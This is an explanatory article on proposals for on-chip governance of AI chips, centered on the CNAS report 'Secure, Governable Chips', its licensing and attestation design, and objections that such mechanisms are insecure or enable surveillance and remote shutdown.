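# "Secure, Governable Chips" and the objections that on-chip governance is infeasible or dangerous

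## The 2024 proposal for governable AI chips

On-chip governance is the idea that governments could enforce rules about the use of AI chips through security features in the chips or in hardware attached to them. Such a feature, called an on-chip governance mechanism, might confirm which country a chip is in, report how much computation it has done, or stop it from running once a permission has lapsed. Later writers mostly use the term "hardware-enabled mechanism". The best-known statement of the idea is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Critics have objected that no such feature can withstand an attacker who has physical access to the chip, and that the features would put weaknesses, surveillance and a remote off switch into other people's computers.

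### Why the authors looked to the chip

Developers train and run the largest AI models on thousands of specialized processors in data centers. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* lists four advantages this gives a regulator. Large-scale computing power is detectable, because a big training run needs a building and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can turn a buyer away, and quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and operations. None of that holds for an algorithm, which anyone can copy. The fourth advantage is a highly concentrated supply chain. As of 2023, three companies (TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States) dominated the making of advanced logic chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of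 the field. The CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips* concludes that because a small number of allied countries hold the supply chain for the most advanced chips, only those countries would have to agree before every such chip carried the mechanisms.

The United States already uses this point of control. In October 2022 the Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the rules to some consumer graphics processors and to dozens of countries it suspected of passing chips on. *Secure, Governable Chips* describes these controls as blunt and easy to evade. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), which Fist wrote with Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, explains why at more length. Exporters screen buyers against the Entity List, the government's blacklist of organizations, but a smuggler can set up a shell company in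 hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Because officials have no reliable way to tell who holds a chip after export, the rules cover every shipment above a certain performance level, including those to harmless buyers, and give foreign firms a reason to design American parts out of their products. By February 2026 Washington had opened conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that the success of this policy depends less on how strict the conditions are than on how credibly anyone can audit them once the chips are in China.

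### How the chip would enforce a rule

The example architecture in the CNAS report is for high-performance data center chips. It centers on a security module, a protected part of the chip that checks firmware and licenses and can stop the chip from running. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. Anyone who can replace it can change most of what the chip does, so the sequence begins with the firmware.

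When the chip starts, the security module checks that its firmware is genuine by verifying a digital signature, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The module also checks that the firmware is current. A genuine but outdated version may contain a flaw that attackers have learned to exploit, and a user who wanted to escape the rules would have good reason to reinstall it. Rollback protection prevents this by stopping earlier versions from running once an update is in place, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains. *Secure, Governable Chips* emphasizes this protection because users then have to install the repair if researchers find a flaw in the mechanism.

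Next, where the rules call for one, the module checks for a valid operating license, a digitally signed permission that the chip needs to keep working and that the holder must renew periodically. The manufacturer or a regulator issues each license for a single chip, so a buyer cannot copy a lawful chip's license onto a smuggled one. "Secure, Governable Chips" compares the license to the product key that unlocks proprietary software. If the firmware or the license fails its check, the module blocks the chip.

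A license can run for a set time or a set amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the second kind as offline licensing. The license unlocks a set number of operations or memory transfers, and when the chip has used them up it shuts down or drops to a reduced capacity. Renewal could depend on almost any condition. Fist told Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, that a protocol might let a developer deploy a model only after it had scored above some threshold on a safety evaluation.

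Because licenses can stop a chip but can't show what it has been doing, "Secure, Governable Chips" also proposes remote attestation, a signed statement by which a chip proves to a distant party what it is and what software it runs. The statement is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it, so it comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor whose code and data are shielded from the rest of the machine and from its operator.

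Suppose a developer has to show a regulator how much computation a training run used. (A White House executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required American developers to report runs above a threshold.) The chip would count its operations, which Nvidia's data center chips can already do for performance monitoring. The TEE would then sign a report stating the total and which firmware counted it. The regulator would check the signature against a key that the manufacturer had fixed in the chip, check that the firmware was a version it trusted, and accept the number. The regulator would not see the model, the code or the training data.

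Parts of this are ordinary commercial practice. Intel describes an attestation service for its own processors and Nvidia's H100. Software fetches a signed report from the hardware, sends it to the service and receives a signed token in return. But verifying one chip and its software is much easier than verifying a training run. The H100's TEE, which Nvidia markets as confidential computing, began as a feature for single chips. The largest runs use hundreds or thousands of chips together, so someone has to add up their counts and make sure none is missing.

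### What a license would limit

An operating license can limit how much computing a forbidden buyer gets from diverted chips. In a hypothetical case, a company buys 1,000 chips, each with a 90-day license, and diverts them all to a forbidden buyer on day 10. The authorities find out before day 90 and refuse to renew the licenses. Each chip can run for 80 days after the diversion, so together they provide at most 80,000 chip-days, a chip-day being one chip running for one day. Without licenses, the same chips would have provided about 1.45 million chip-days after the diversion if they had a working life of four years.

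With 30-day licenses, the diverter gets only 20,000 chip-days, but every lawful customer then depends on a monthly renewal. If the authorities notice the diversion only on day 100, after one routine renewal of a 90-day license, the chips run until day 180 and the diverter gets 170,000 chip-days. Licenses don't detect diversion, so "Secure, Governable Chips" says the mechanisms would need a way to track who owns data center chips and, where required, some form of inspection.

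These calculations assume that the security module works even when the diverter is trying to defeat it. The diverter must be unable to cut the module out of the circuit, load firmware without the license check, stop or reset the clock that measures the 90 days, or forge a license, and the issuer must keep its signing key secret. The license can still be useful if the module fails on some chips. If the diverter breaks 100 of the 1,000 chips and those run for the rest of their four years, the total is about 217,000 chip-days, nearly three times the original limit but still a small part of what unlicensed chips would have delivered. If one cheap attack works on every chip, the license no longer limits the diverter at all. The cost of an attack per chip, and whether it can spread as software, therefore matter more than whether a laboratory can defeat the module once. James Petrie's *Near-Term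 Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) makes a similar point about a firmware version of the scheme, arguing that attacks exist but might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

### The authors' answers to the objections

"Secure, Governable Chips" answers the objection that the idea is far-fetched by arguing that much of the technology is already on sale. On-chip mechanisms keep unauthorized applications from being installed on iPhones, and Google uses them to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Many multiplayer video games prevent cheating with the Trusted Platform Module, a security device in the player's computer. AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia all sell chips with many of the necessary features. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 has firmware verification, rollback protection and secure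 memory that keeps its contents without power. Petrie thought that chips with those three features could support a basic license within a year.

These examples support the claim to different degrees. Google owns the chips it checks, so the party with physical access wants the check to succeed, whereas a smuggler running a data center would want it to fail. The iPhone and the games are closer comparisons because the mechanism restrains the person holding the device, but few phone owners have the budget of a state or a large company. There is also less commercial evidence for licensing hardware functions than there appeared to be in 2024. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri cited Intel On Demand, which let customers pay to unlock features already present in a processor. Shilov reported in *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* that Intel archived the project's public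 code repository in November 2025, apparently ending active development. This suggests weak customer demand more than a problem with the engineering.

"Secure, Governable Chips" concedes the main objection on security, that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Nvidia itself says that the H100 generation's confidential computing is not meant to resist "sophisticated physical attacks". The paper argues that how strong the security must be depends on who holds the chip, and it distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the holder has little will or means to defeat the mechanism, and ordinary commercial security may be enough. In a covertly adversarial setting, the holder might cheat, and might have the money to do it well, but has much to lose from being caught. In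 an openly adversarial setting, the holder will attack the chip by any available means and does not care who knows. "Adversary" is a computer security term for anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company evading a regulation.

Tamper-evident hardware shows lasting signs of interference, like a seal that nobody can replace once it has broken, while tamper-proof hardware is meant to prevent interference altogether. Periodic inspections may deter a holder who fears exposure from interfering with a tamper-evident chip, but they no longer have this effect once the holder stops admitting inspectors.

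*Secure, Governable Chips* calls adequate hardware security, and these two protections above all, the primary technical challenge. It estimates that leading firms could meet this challenge in 18 months to 4 years, and expects the other missing pieces of the architecture to need only moderate effort. In Ansari's account of the estimate, the new chips would take a further 4 years to become widespread enough to matter, so a working regime would be in place between five and a half and eight years after serious work begins. These figures are three policy researchers' judgment of what chip companies could do, and no company has committed to them. At least one hard design problem was also unsolved when the paper was written. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists among its research questions how to reconcile tamper protection with the performance required of high-end AI chips. Later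 assessments of feasibility have varied widely.

"Secure, Governable Chips" responds to concerns about abuse by arguing that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring nor backdoors, which are hidden ways into a device that its owner hasn't been told about. Users would know the mechanism was there. For verification, the user would make a specific claim and the hardware would support it, so information would leave the chip only as that claim and nobody outside could continuously monitor the work. The paper also proposes confining the mechanisms mainly to the specialized data center chips that export controls already cover. Consumer graphics processors would be exempt unless they too came under export controls, in which case they would have only limited features.

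The December 2024 paper also contrasts Apple's Secure Enclave, which it offers as a model, with the Clipper chip, which it offers as a warning. The Secure Enclave is a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that protects the owner by restricting what software the device will start. The Clipper chip, designed by the US National Security Agency, had a built-in backdoor through which officials could reach private data. Fist and his CNAS co-authors add that licensing does not imply a power to shut chips down at will, that they do not advocate such a power, and that issuing a license could require the agreement of several parties, companies as well as governments. An issuer that withholds a renewal cannot stop a chip immediately, but it can stop the chip when the license expires. This fits the ordinary meaning of a kill switch, which is any means by which someone other than the user can disable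 a device remotely. Critics dispute whether disclosing such a feature is enough to keep it from being a backdoor.

### Rollout and recommendations

Because some settings are harder to secure than others, "Secure, Governable Chips" proposes starting before the hardest problem is solved. In the short term, firmware updates could put an early form of operating license on exported chips, tied to the terms of the export license. The paper suggests this as an extra precaution for shipments that the government already plans to approve to places with a high risk of diversion. If it failed, the authorities would be about where they are now. The next step is to make chips tamper-evident, which may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would move toward full tamper-proofing, making inspections less necessary. The mechanisms would only then suit a country that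 refuses inspectors and has the laboratories and time to attack the chips, which is roughly China's position in the export control debate.

"Secure, Governable Chips" addresses its recommendations to the US government, except for one to the chip companies. It recommends that the White House issue an executive order creating an interagency working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that sets technical standards. The group would aim to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data center chips. Its staff would come from the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation and the intelligence agencies, and a panel from industry and academia would advise on standards. The paper also recommends that NIST help fund work that can proceed outside the chip companies, such as tamper-proof enclosures, and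 publish reference designs.

The harder problem is financial incentive, since a chip designer gains little by building a feature that restrains its own customers. "Secure, Governable Chips" proposes an "advance export market commitment," an idea borrowed from vaccine policy, where governments have guaranteed a market for a vaccine that did not yet exist. The Department of Commerce would promise chip firms access to foreign buyers if they built a specified set of security features. It might promise not to extend controls to new countries, or relax its presumption of denial (the practice of refusing a license unless the applicant gives strong reasons) for lower-risk customers in China. Export restrictions cost chip firms a great deal of revenue, so the promise could be worth a lot to them without costing the Treasury anything. The department had already hinted at such a bargain in October 2023,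 when it asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of dangerous models and said it might exempt chips with such features from the controls.

"Secure, Governable Chips" also recommends testing the mechanisms against attack before anyone relies on them. The Commerce Department would grant export licenses flexibly, depending on the destination and the chip's security features, so that each design faced easier conditions before harder ones. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would run red-teaming, in which hired experts try to break the system, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report. A public prize for breaking the security features of chips already on the market could start immediately. The State and Commerce Departments would seek common standards with allies in the supply chain, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea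 and Japan. The paper advises chip firms to start early so that they are the first to enter any markets that open.

"Secure, Governable Chips" argues for starting soon because hardware takes years to develop, while a need for strict controls could arise faster. It notes that governments could require the features now and leave them unused until some danger called for them. This is prudent if one trusts the governments concerned, but it would also put the power to restrict chips in place before anyone had settled when to use it. By the end of 2024, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri were asking for something more modest in the near term. They judged one mechanism, location verification, ready to implement immediately. It checks where a chip is, most often by timing signals between the chip and servers at known places. For licensing and the other mechanisms, they asked for research funding, did not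 push for any particular design, and acknowledged that some of the mechanisms they favored might prove ineffective or counterproductive.

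## The objection that the mechanisms cannot be made secure

Most security features on chips protect the owner. The security module in a phone keeps a thief from reading the owner's messages, and confidential computing on an Nvidia H100 shields a cloud customer's data from other customers and from the company that runs the machine. An operating license instead restricts the owner, who has physical access to the chip, can buy spares to practice on, and can spend months trying to defeat the license in secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats this reversal as the core of the security problem. Because the user is now a possible attacker, protection against physical tampering may have to be unusually reliable.

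Existing products offer limited reassurance. In a 2024 working paper for the research organization RAND, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues found that Nvidia had designed the H100's protections for clouds that many customers share. They wrote, in a sentence Ansari quotes, that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack" (a GPU is a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI). *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that attackers have broken even smartphone TEEs designed to resist physical attack. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* (2025) reports that physical attacks have also defeated Intel's and AMD's trusted enclaves.

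### How one flaw could free every chip

The security researcher Rohlf (2024) made a strong version of this objection three months after the CNAS report appeared. Rohlf compares the mechanisms to digital rights management, the software locks meant to stop people from copying films and games, and argues that an implementation must be near perfect to have long-term value. Much of the argument depends on how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips.

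Suppose an attacker spends a fixed sum F finding a way around the mechanism and another sum c on each chip, so that bypassing the mechanism on N chips costs F + cN. Rohlf's condition for a useful mechanism is that c stays high. A firmware bug can break that condition, because once someone has written code to exploit it, c is close to zero. With a hypothetical F of $10 million, the attack costs about $1,000 a chip for 10,000 chips and about $100 a chip for 100,000. If every chip instead held its own key, and extracting each key took $50,000 of laboratory work, bypassing the mechanism on 100,000 chips would cost more than $5 billion.

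Repairing a flaw is also harder than for ordinary software because, as Rohlf points out, the devices are in an adversary's hands. Rollback protection doesn't help, because a diverter with a working exploit will not install the update. The issuer could refuse to renew licenses for outdated firmware, but that would work only until the exploit bypassed the license check. A flaw in the circuitry stays in every chip already sold.

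Rohlf says that if some chips above the export threshold have no governance mechanism, the adversary will simply use those. O'Gara and colleagues say that manufacturers are producing unprotected chips in growing numbers, so each year spent developing the mechanisms adds to the stock. They also think the hardware's short life helps somewhat. If an AI chip stays in use for about three years, or buyers move to a new generation every two, designers can fix known flaws in the next generation and attackers have to start again. This helps only if attackers take a good part of a chip's working life to find a flaw.

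CNAS cited the iPhone as evidence that such protection can work. Rohlf grants that Apple's Secure Enclave has largely held up in recent years, but expects an adversary to invest far more in evading an export control than anyone invests in unlocking a phone.

### What the assessments found

In a RAND paper, Kulp and colleagues examined offline licensing, under which a chip drops to 1 percent of its performance when its license expires, and a "fixed set", which allows fast connections only among a preauthorized group of chips. They concluded that more research was needed on keeping such mechanisms secure when an adversary has the chips. Kulp, O'Gara and others later wrote up an August 2024 workshop where specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy discussed possible attacks and missing components.

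The workshop paper shows that the damage from one compromised chip depends on the mechanism. A diverter has to compromise each chip to escape licensing. Escaping a limit on cluster size may require compromising only a few devices and using them as a bridge between groups that are supposed to be separate, since some training methods need to pass only averaged results between groups. An attack that is too expensive to repeat 10,000 times could therefore still defeat the cluster limit.

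Much of the engineering problem comes from the size and heat of AI chips. Some commercial security modules already erase their keys when someone opens the case, a feature called tamper response. But researchers have mostly studied such protections on smart cards and microcontrollers, which use little power. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so an enclosure has to let heat out without giving an attacker access to the chip. The enclosure also makes it harder for technicians to replace failed parts.

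False alarms matter too, because a large cluster could produce many of them. If each enclosure raised one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. That might be tolerable if each alarm only turned on a warning light, but not if it erased the key that the chip needs to start or burned out the chip's fuses, both of which O'Gara and colleagues list as options.

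Sensors also stop working when the power is off, for instance while a chip is in transit. The workshop paper suggests backup batteries or continuous power during shipping. Another possibility is an enclosure whose tiny manufacturing irregularities generate the key. This needs no battery, because drilling through the enclosure would change the irregularities and the chip could no longer reconstruct the key. All of this would have to be tested on high-performance chips, and the paper suggests starting with reprogrammable chips if the AI chip companies won't cooperate. Meanwhile, some of the attacker's equipment, including electron microscopes, is getting cheaper.

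In a broader review in April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 governance mechanisms by how close they are to use. Ansari reviewed work published from 2022 onward and rated each mechanism on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", taking the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Ansari found that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature. Of the six that Ansari puts at the core of treaty verification, four still require research and development, which on this scale means that they are plausible but lack working prototypes. These four are counting operations on the chip, proving cryptographically how a developer trained a model, hardware off-switches, and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (a separate processor that checks rules inside a sealed enclosure). Governments can already use the other two, physical inspection and controls on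 chipmaking supplies, so the lack of maturity is in the electronics more than in verification as a whole.

These judgments are useful for finding gaps, because a specialist can tell from a published design that it does not address heat or that nobody has built it. But reading and discussion cannot establish the cost of an attack, which requires giving capable people the hardware and a budget. The assessments are also not independent of one another. Kulp worked on two of them, James Petrie co-wrote the workshop paper and is the main designer of hardware off-switches, and Ansari takes the development timeline from CNAS. Ansari also acknowledges that the ratings are one author's reading of the literature, with no formal polling of experts, and that companies or intelligence agencies may have made unpublished progress.

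The H100 has also undergone some outside testing. It passed validation at Level 2 of four under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for products that contain cryptography, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Corsec is the consultancy that worked with Nvidia on the validation, which carries certificate number 5446. The H100 had been under test since February 2024, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*. Level 2 requires a coating, seal or lock that shows damage if someone gets through to the secrets inside. Only the higher levels require a product to detect an intrusion and erase its keys, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest Levels 3 and 4 as a model for AI chip enclosures, with additions for high-performance hardware. The standard also concerns the protection of cryptographic functions, so validation does not test whether an owner could get around an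 operating license.

### Tamper evidence and the price of an attack

Ansari replies that governance hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable. A company trying to avoid a reporting rule will mostly look for weaknesses in firmware, and signed firmware can deal with many of those. A well-funded smuggler may attempt some physical attacks. A state with a semiconductor laboratory can edit the circuits of an individual chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible that even a state would do so thousands of times. The hardware then needs to make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and smugglers, and to leave traces when a state interferes.

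Tamper evidence and inspection help address this objection. "Secure, Governable Chips" suggests that occasional visits might be enough, and a sampling calculation supports this. If a holder has altered a fraction f of its chips and inspectors examine n at random, the probability of finding at least one altered chip is about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1 percent altered, examining 300 chips gives a 95 percent chance of discovery, whether the site holds 10,000 chips or a million. The calculation assumes that tampering leaves reliable traces and that the holder presents every chip. Inspectors can't examine chips that have been smuggled away, although a holder who can't produce a registered chip would have to account for it.

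Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI), applies a rule from cryptography for the covertly adversarial setting. Under this rule, the threat of exposure deters cheating when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure is greater than the expected gain. The defender therefore doesn't have to catch every attempt, because a cheater loses if caught once.

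Cankaya also identifies two weaknesses in this reasoning. First, an adversary can rehearse in secret on a copy of the equipment and use only attacks that have proved reliable. Second, an anomaly doesn't prove cheating, because a stray cosmic ray can also corrupt a record. A cheat can therefore blame a malfunction, while inspectors who treat every fault as a violation will soon wreck the agreement. The parties need to agree in advance on how they will investigate a mismatch.

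Raising c, the attacker's cost per chip, may be enough against large-scale diversion even without inspectors. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret non-state project with a billion-dollar budget. Such a project could spend at most $100,000 per chip. It could not afford to unlock 10,000 chips if the defense pushed the cost above that, and a much lower cost might already make renting computing power elsewhere more sensible. Petrie's more ambitious goal is to defend against a state that attacks the chips openly.

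### Thousands of license checks on one chip

Petrie tries to keep c high by removing the single point of failure. The CNAS architecture has one security module per chip, so a diverter who disables that module can use the chip without restriction. Petrie would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, through the chip's working parts, and each block would have its own license check. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that its holder has shielded and disconnected from the internet, so the blocks are off unless they have recently received permission.

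When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a nonce, a long random number used only once, and the chip's owner sends it to the authorizer. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit and, if the license is genuine, adds a set amount to the allowance. Each operation uses one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's ordinary work, which might be adding numbers or routing data, and the whole computation goes wrong. An old license cannot be reused because the nonce has changed. The chip holds only the public key, so it contains no secret to steal.

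Petrie estimates that a block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks the estimate leaves little room for defenses against glitches and against leaks through power use.

The benefit of having so many blocks depends on whether they fail separately. Suppose an attacker can disable a block without damaging the chip 99.9 percent of the time, and has to disable 5,000 of them. Fewer than 1 percent of the chips would survive. But if all the blocks share a mistake in their logic, one method may work on all of them, and having more copies would not help. To address this, Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use no public-key cryptography and some that use no cryptography.

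The authorizer's signing keys are still a central target, because a thief who obtained them could issue unlimited licenses. In Petrie's example, a million chips each have a thousand blocks, and each block needs two licenses a day, so the authorizer must produce two billion signatures daily. The damage from a theft would be smaller if several parties had to cooperate in signing and if different batches of chips used different keys.

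The design uses standard circuit components, but Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated it or tested it against physical attack. It could only go into new chips.

### Moving verification outside the chip

Cankaya's proposal does not require a trustworthy chip. Cankaya argues that full assurance against tampering by a highly capable adversary is unlikely in the near future, "if ever", and that rival states would not trust each other's chips anyway. The proposed system therefore attaches to existing AI hardware and uses components already on the market.

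Simple devices called network taps record the traffic between the AI servers. The operator keeps the recordings, and the other side receives only signed hashes, short digital fingerprints that commit the operator to the contents without revealing them. Later the other side picks some records at random, and the operator has to put them into a sealed computing environment with no outside connection. This environment reruns the work and checks that it matches the recorded traffic. It releases only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether the model was on an approved list. Because each side may suspect the equipment, several processors from different supply chains compute the hashes and compare results.

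Cankaya wants installation to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 percent. These figures are targets rather than measurements, and the draft invites corrections. The scheme would require physical control of the site. The parties would have to continuously monitor the perimeter, everyone who enters the data center, and every device they touch, and use sensors to detect suspicious radio or acoustic signals. Inspectors would check samples of the equipment.

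Two governments that both want an agreement might accept such terms, but a smuggler would not, and a tap in a declared data center cannot disable a chip in an undeclared one. Cankaya's system is therefore a substitute for on-chip reporting in a treaty, but it does little to solve the export control problem that CNAS started from.

### How much security each use needs

Much of the disagreement comes from setting different standards. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sets the strictest, which is that even highly sophisticated tampering must offer no technically viable way around the check without permanently disabling the device. No published AI chip design has been shown to meet this standard. A company that reports its training runs to its own government, and would lose a great deal if inspectors caught it cheating, may need little more than signed firmware and tamper evidence, although someone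 still has to make attestation work across thousands of chips at once. A cluster limit needs more protection than a license does, because a few compromised devices could defeat the limit.

The objection is hardest to assess for chips diverted to China. Ansari and Petrie are right that a license can be worth having even if a laboratory can break some chips. Rohlf is right that the eventual user may have a state's resources and needs to find only one method that works cheaply on every chip. No one yet knows whether a successful attack on one chip can be turned into a routine procedure, and until someone does, the two views are compatible. Paid attempts to break real hardware could provide evidence on this and would be more informative than another round of ratings.

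The CNAS estimate of 18 months to 4 years has not had a fair test either, because it covers how long leading chip firms would need once they started work, and no firm has publicly committed to the full architecture. Counted from January 2024, the estimate puts adequate hardware security between July 2025 and January 2028. The early date has passed, and according to Ansari, neither flexible hardware-enabled guarantees nor Petrie's off-switches had reached fabrication or attack testing by April 2026.

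If work began in December 2026, the same estimate would give a secure design between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. With four more years for the chips to spread, the system would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects chipmaking to stay concentrated enough to enforce such a requirement until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and about 2036 on optimistic ones.

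## The objection that the mechanisms are dangerous

If engineers secure an operating license against the chip's owner, the owner will be unable to remove it even when the issuer misuses it. Technical success therefore adds to the worries of a second group of critics, who fear that the mechanisms would give attackers a new way into the chips, that governments would use them for surveillance, and that license issuers would abuse their power to refuse licenses. These critics also expect foreign customers to turn away from American hardware.

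### Nvidia's post and the Clipper chip

Nvidia, whose chips the rules would mainly affect, rejects the idea outright. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, responded to proposals for controls that could disable graphics processors remotely "without user knowledge and consent" in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argues that such a control would be a single point of failure and would help hackers, and that users could do nothing about it because it is part of the hardware. He compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He also rejects the comparison with features that let people locate or wipe their phones remotely, because those features are optional and the owner controls them.

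Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls strongly but let the government decrypt them through key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key. Each chip had its own key, split between two federal agencies. During a call, the chip sent a block of data identifying itself so that investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves of the key and decrypt the conversation. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the receiving chip checked this block only with a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make encrypted calls that investigators could not decrypt with the escrowed keys.

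Reber writes that researchers found flaws in the Clipper chip through which "malicious parties" could tamper with the system. Blaze's attack let users escape the government's access but did not let strangers listen in. Clipper is therefore better evidence that people get around controls they dislike than that such controls let hackers in. However, anyone who had stolen both sets of escrowed keys could have decrypted many calls.

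The Clipper case also complicates Reber's definition. He condemns control without the user's knowledge, but people called Clipper's escrow system a backdoor even though the government had announced it publicly. A CNAS operating license would be equally public, which answers the charge of secrecy. But if every advanced chip carried the mechanism, buyers could refuse it only by going without the chips, so their consent would mean less. Disclosure also doesn't reduce the concentration of power, since a thief could still steal the signing key and the issuer could still refuse a renewal.

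Independent privacy and security researchers appear to have written little about the CNAS report itself. Rohlf discusses it by name but mostly asks whether the mechanisms would work. Much of the argument about danger comes from Nvidia, industry associations and policy groups. One of these groups, the Center for Data Innovation, called RAND's similar licensing design a "kill switch" as early as March 2024, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI*.

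### A new way in for attackers

Any added component can contain mistakes, and a governance component needs unusually deep access to the chip. Rohlf points out that trusted execution environments have often had the same kinds of software flaws as ordinary operating systems, including memory errors, partly because programmers usually write them in C. TechNet, an association of technology companies, warns that features untested under real conditions may give attackers more places to try to get in.

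How much harm an attacker could do depends on which key they steal. The key that signs operating licenses can only grant permission, so a thief could use it to license smuggled chips but not to switch off anyone's chip. To switch chips off, an attacker would have to stop renewals, perhaps by destroying the key or knocking out the issuer's servers. If a million chips held 90-day licenses with evenly spread expiry dates, and customers renewed only on the last day, about 11,000 chips would stop on each day of the outage. With 30-day licenses, about 33,000 would stop each day, so the short licenses that work best against smugglers also make an outage more damaging. Customers could protect themselves by renewing a few weeks early.

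The key that signs firmware is more dangerous, because a thief could use it to install code that spies on the user or disables the chip. This danger already exists on any chip that accepts signed updates, including the H100. A governance scheme could make it worse by requiring owners to install each update to keep their chips running, which would leave them little time to check whether it was safe.

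The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says people could die if a disabled chip supports health care or critical infrastructure and has no backup. Reber likewise lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the uses of Nvidia's processors. CNAS would limit the mechanisms mainly to data center chips, which would exclude much of the equipment on Reber's list. But hospitals also use software that runs in data centers, and the danger to them would depend on whether an expired license disabled a chip or only slowed it down.

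Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) give the fullest reply on security in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They concede that the rule-checking processor in their sealed enclosure adds some attack surface. They would keep the processor as simple as possible and publish its design so that outsiders could look for flaws. It would never need to communicate over the internet. Staff could carry updates and licenses into a data center with no outside connection, and the owner could review whatever came out.

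"Secure, Governable Chips" also argues that the additions would protect the owner. The enclosure would block many physical attacks that work on today's AI chips, and the processor could encrypt a model before it left the chip, so a dishonest employee could not steal a usable copy. These benefits are plausible, but without a finished design nobody can weigh them against the new flaws.

### Surveillance

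If a chip can sign true statements about its work, any authority with the power to demand those statements can get them. CNAS answers that users would choose which claims to make. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that users would always know what the chip was reporting and could refuse an illegal demand. Neither point helps users much when a government has lawfully made the reports a condition of doing business.

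Petrie and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that governments could, in principle, use on-chip mechanisms for more efficient mass surveillance. They replied that a determined government already has cruder means, such as letting only licensed cloud companies buy powerful chips and ordering those companies to watch their customers. This is a fair answer to the worry that the mechanisms would make surveillance possible for the first time. It is less reassuring to someone who worries that they would make surveillance easier, because automatic signed reports would probably be cheaper to collect and harder to falsify than a cloud company's records.

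The designers have also had to withdraw part of their promise of privacy. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, claimed that if chips checked the rules themselves, nobody would need a registry of chips, a way to locate them or human inspectors. By April 2025 the designers thought this unrealistic because no one could justify that much trust in tamper protection before it had been widely used. Early versions would need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a list of who owns the chips and where they are. Some policies would also require users to send information to an authority, because a chip cannot detect whether someone searching for software vulnerabilities intends to repair or exploit them.

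### The power to refuse a license

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe licenses more frankly than the earlier CNAS report, of which Aarne was the lead author. They write that requiring a license for general use makes it "effectively a remote off-switch", and that withholding renewal is the only reliable way to build one. The owner has time to appeal or go to court before the license expires, but the issuer still decides whether to renew it.

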